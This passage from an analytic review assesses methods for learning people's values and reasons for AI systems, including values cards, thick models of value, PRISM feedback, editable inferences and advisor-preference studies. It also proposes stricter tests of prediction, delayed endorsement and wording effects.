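Most people would probably have noticed a badly wrong card, so the 89.1% is some evidence that the cards are accurate. But the participants had just helped write their cards, and the choice-blindness experiments show that people can sincerely defend an opinion they didn't express. The cards are also flattering. Few people would object to being described as someone who acknowledges the limits of their knowledge, whether or not they do.

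Klingefjord and colleagues showed participants a mixture of cards and asked which values would be wise in the scenario they had chosen. Participants picked cards written for that scenario 38.2% of the time and cards written for other scenarios 38.3% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that the values generalise to new situations, but the cards may instead be too general to distinguish one situation from another.

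A stricter test would have a learner use a participant's card to predict how that person would rank several replies to the girl. The predictions should be more accurate with that card than with one from another participant who chose the same scenario. If they aren't, the card may contain only what most people would approve of.

Accuracy about individuals matters less if the aim is a policy for everyone. People can reasonably accept rules because they had a fair say in them, and feeling represented is relevant to that. But the fact that people feel represented gives an assistant much less reason to act for one of them on the basis of their card.

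### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues, who include all three designers of Moral Graph Elicitation, cite that method as an example of what they call a *thick model of value*. Such a model specifies what can count as a value and how values relate to one another, but not which values people should hold.

They argue that preference rankings are too permissive because rankings reflect anything that influences a choice, including addiction. Values written as plain text have a similar problem. If developers tell an AI system to "be helpful" and a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the system could supply them, refuse, or explain the ideas without giving answers. The instruction doesn't settle which is helpful. Similarly, a person who writes "Abolish the Police" may be showing loyalty to a group or summarising a considered view about public safety.

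A thick model might exclude considerations that are only means to an end, or accept a value only if it came from dealing with real moral situations. It might also require a new value to improve on an old one. For example, someone torn between honesty and tact might adopt respect for the listener, because it explains when each should take priority.

These restrictions could also exclude something the person values. Someone who says "Abortion is murder" may mean it literally and think that obeying the rule is what matters. A chatbot that keeps asking what good the rule protects could produce a milder card, which the person accepts because it isn't false. Klingefjord and colleagues found that people whose opening messages sounded more ideological were no less likely to say their values expressed what they cared about. The chatbot may have found the concern behind the slogan, or the participants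 may have been easily satisfied. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

### Reasons in existing feedback

Developers already have many written reasons, because some datasets ask people to explain why they preferred one AI response to another. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, analysed such feedback from PRISM, using only conversations about values or controversial subjects. A language model sorted the reasons that people gave, and one comment could contain several:

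| Reason for the preference | Share of feedback |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55.7% |
| Factual accuracy | 29.5% |
| Fluency | 17.4% |
| Diversity | 11.7% |
| Agreement with the person's values | 11.4% |

If values had been a major influence, people should have mentioned them more often when the two responses expressed very different values. Yao and colleagues divided the pairs of responses into four groups by how much their values differed. The share of feedback that mentioned values was 5.7%, 15.5%, 13.9% and 10.4%, from the most similar pairs to the least similar.

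Values may have influenced more than 11.4% of the preferences, since someone may call a response helpful because it supports their side, and people don't always know why they prefer something. But the figures are a good reason not to treat every preference as an endorsement of the values in the preferred response.

Yao and colleagues recommend asking about values directly. In their study, more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore ranked the values relevant to a question, then wrote an answer guided by that ranking. Two of them wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation. The participant from Singapore cared about accuracy, while the one from China emphasised public safety and social order. They might disagree about a true report likely to cause panic, but a dataset containing only their conclusions would not show this.

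A language model judged 95.3% of the written answers to be consistent with the person's ranked values. When the researchers swapped the top two values, the figure fell to 84.5%, so the order of the values contains information about the answer. However, the researchers had told participants to base their answers on the ranking. The result shows that participants could do this, but not that the same values would guide them if nobody had asked for a ranking.

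General questionnaires were much less informative. Participants had completed a standard 21-item questionnaire about how much they valued things like security, achievement and independence. Yao and colleagues used their answers to predict which of two values a participant would rank higher in a specific situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Inferences that a person can edit

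A learner can also infer a person's reasons and let the person correct them. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model write reasons for choosing each option in a collection of moral dilemmas, then condense them into ten considerations, such as privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. For each consideration, the program finds a direction in the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a text, which lets it estimate how much any option involves that consideration.

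In the experiment, people made 20 choices about which of two actions was "more ethical or understandable". After each choice, some participants saw three statements about what the program had inferred, and could keep or remove each one. Others could adjust the strength of feeling described in each statement, on a five-level scale. The program used both the choices and the edits to fit the person's weights.

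For one choice and two considerations, the program looks for the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that minimise

−log σ(*w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂) + (μ/2) × [(*w*₁ − *f*₁)² + (*w*₂ − *f*₂)²]

Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are how much more the chosen option involves each consideration, *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the weights that the person's edits suggest, and μ is how much the program trusts the edits. The first part is the usual penalty for failing to predict the choice, and the second is a penalty for departing from the edits. (The full method also pulls every weight towards zero.)

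Suppose someone chooses an option that scores one unit higher on both privacy and tradition. With μ = 1 and no edits, so that both *f*s are 0, the program gives each consideration a weight of 0.34, because the choice doesn't show which one mattered. If the person keeps the statement about privacy and removes the one about tradition, so that *f*₁ is 1 and *f*₂ is 0, the weights become 1.20 and 0.20.

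Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on choices they had not used to fit the weights. Among 450 people who judged moral dilemmas, using the ten named considerations improved accuracy by 8.1 percentage points over ten random directions. The named considerations also did at least as well as ten directions chosen by a standard statistical method to capture the most variation, so making the model readable did not make it less accurate. Letting people keep or remove inferences added another 4.5 points, and the five-level scale added 2.3. The edits helped most when the program had only a few choices to learn from. They could improve accuracy even if the edited reasons had not produced the choices.

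The researchers ran the same experiment with 449 people choosing films. The five-level scale improved accuracy by 2.6 points, but keeping or removing inferences made no detectable difference (−0.7 points). People in the keep-or-remove group still clearly preferred the profile that used their edits to the one based only on their choices. This preference was more than twice as strong as in the corresponding group of the dilemma experiment, where the edits had improved the predictions.

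This is direct evidence that people can endorse a description of themselves that predicts their choices no better than the alternative. The comparison is imperfect because participants judged profiles made with settings fixed in advance, while the accuracy figures come from settings the researchers tuned afterwards. But the fixed settings generally understated the gains in accuracy, so the profiles participants judged are unlikely to have had a gain that the tuned figures missed. The result is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the 89.1% in the values-card study.

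### Agreeing on the decision or on the reasons

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked which matters more to people in an AI advisor, agreement with their decisions or agreement with their reasons. They gave 121 people the same kind of 21-item values questionnaire and used the scores to set up three advisors. In one of eight dilemmas, someone has to choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. For a participant who scored higher on caring for others than on achievement, the advisors were:

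| Advisor | Advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees on both | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care |
| Agrees on the decision only | Go to the party | It will strengthen your reputation |
| Agrees on the reasons only | Stay at home | Caring also means not overextending yourself |

When asked which advisor they would consult about a similar dilemma, participants chose the one that agreed only with their reasons 40% of the time, the one that agreed with both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that agreed only with their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome a different recommendation if it appeals to values they share.

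A simpler explanation is that participants may have chosen an advisor who recommended the option they wanted, whatever the reasons given. The researchers worked out the "agreed" decision from the questionnaire, not from what participants would have decided themselves. Yao and colleagues found that such a questionnaire barely predicts people's priorities in specific situations, so many participants may have favoured the other option, which only one advisor recommended. If participants ignored the reasons entirely and wanted that option 40% of the time, that advisor would get 40% of the choices and the other two would get 30% each, almost exactly what Park and colleagues found.

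Park and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may not match the decisions participants would make. A better test would first ask for each person's own decision. It would also add a fourth advisor that recommends the other option for the other reason, so that people could choose between different reasons for either decision.

The participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or responding to a conflict with someone close to them. Compared with the earlier choices, the balance shifted by 12.9 percentage points from the advisor that agreed only on the reasons towards the one that agreed on both, leaving no clear favourite. Participants declined all three advisors 12% of the time when the advisor would only be consulted, and 38% of the time when it would act for them. Both figures cover the same six tasks, so the subject matter does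 not explain the difference. People may therefore not permit an advisor to act for them even when it matches their measured values.

### Three tests

A useful method should help a learner predict choices that it hasn't seen. People should still endorse what it recorded about them some time later, and rewording the questions shouldn't change the result much. The studies report the following:

| Method | Predicting new choices | Endorsement after a delay | Rewording |
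|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney interviews | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Generative elicitation | Better than no information; no significant gain over a written paragraph in the bread task | Not reported | Not reported |
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Not reported | Not reported; 89.1% felt represented straight after taking part | Not reported |
| Ranked values with written answers | Not reported for individuals; answers usually fitted the ranking | Not reported | Not reported |
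| Editable inferences | 2.3 to 4.5 points better on dilemmas; mixed results on films | Not reported; people preferred the edited profile in the same session | Not reported |

Park and colleagues' study isn't in the table because it tested how people choose advisors, not a way of learning from their reasons.

Only the studies of generative elicitation and editable inferences report results for predicting an individual's new choices, and in both, people made those choices in the same session. Their answers may have been unusually consistent because the reasons were still fresh in their minds. The moral tasks in both studies asked for moral judgements, so success on those tasks doesn't show that a system could predict what people would do.

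To test delayed endorsement, researchers could bring people back after two to four weeks, as Benjamin and colleagues did with investment choices. Each person would try to pick out their own card or profile from a set that included other people's. With four to choose from, a random guess would be right 25% of the time. People might recognise their own wording, so a researcher should first rewrite all the profiles in the same style. Each person could then say which statements they still accept, including some that the researcher had reversed.

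To test whether wording affects the results, the learner would interview the same person twice, using different words, and build a separate profile from each interview. If the profiles lead to different predictions about the same new cases, they partly reflect how the questions were worded. The bread task used different question styles, but it doesn't provide this test because each participant answered only one kind.

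Researchers could combine the two tests by interviewing everyone again after a few weeks, using the original wording for half and new wording for the rest. If the profiles changed about equally in both groups, the cause would be time or ordinary inconsistency. If they changed more in the group with new wording, the difference would show how much the wording had contributed.
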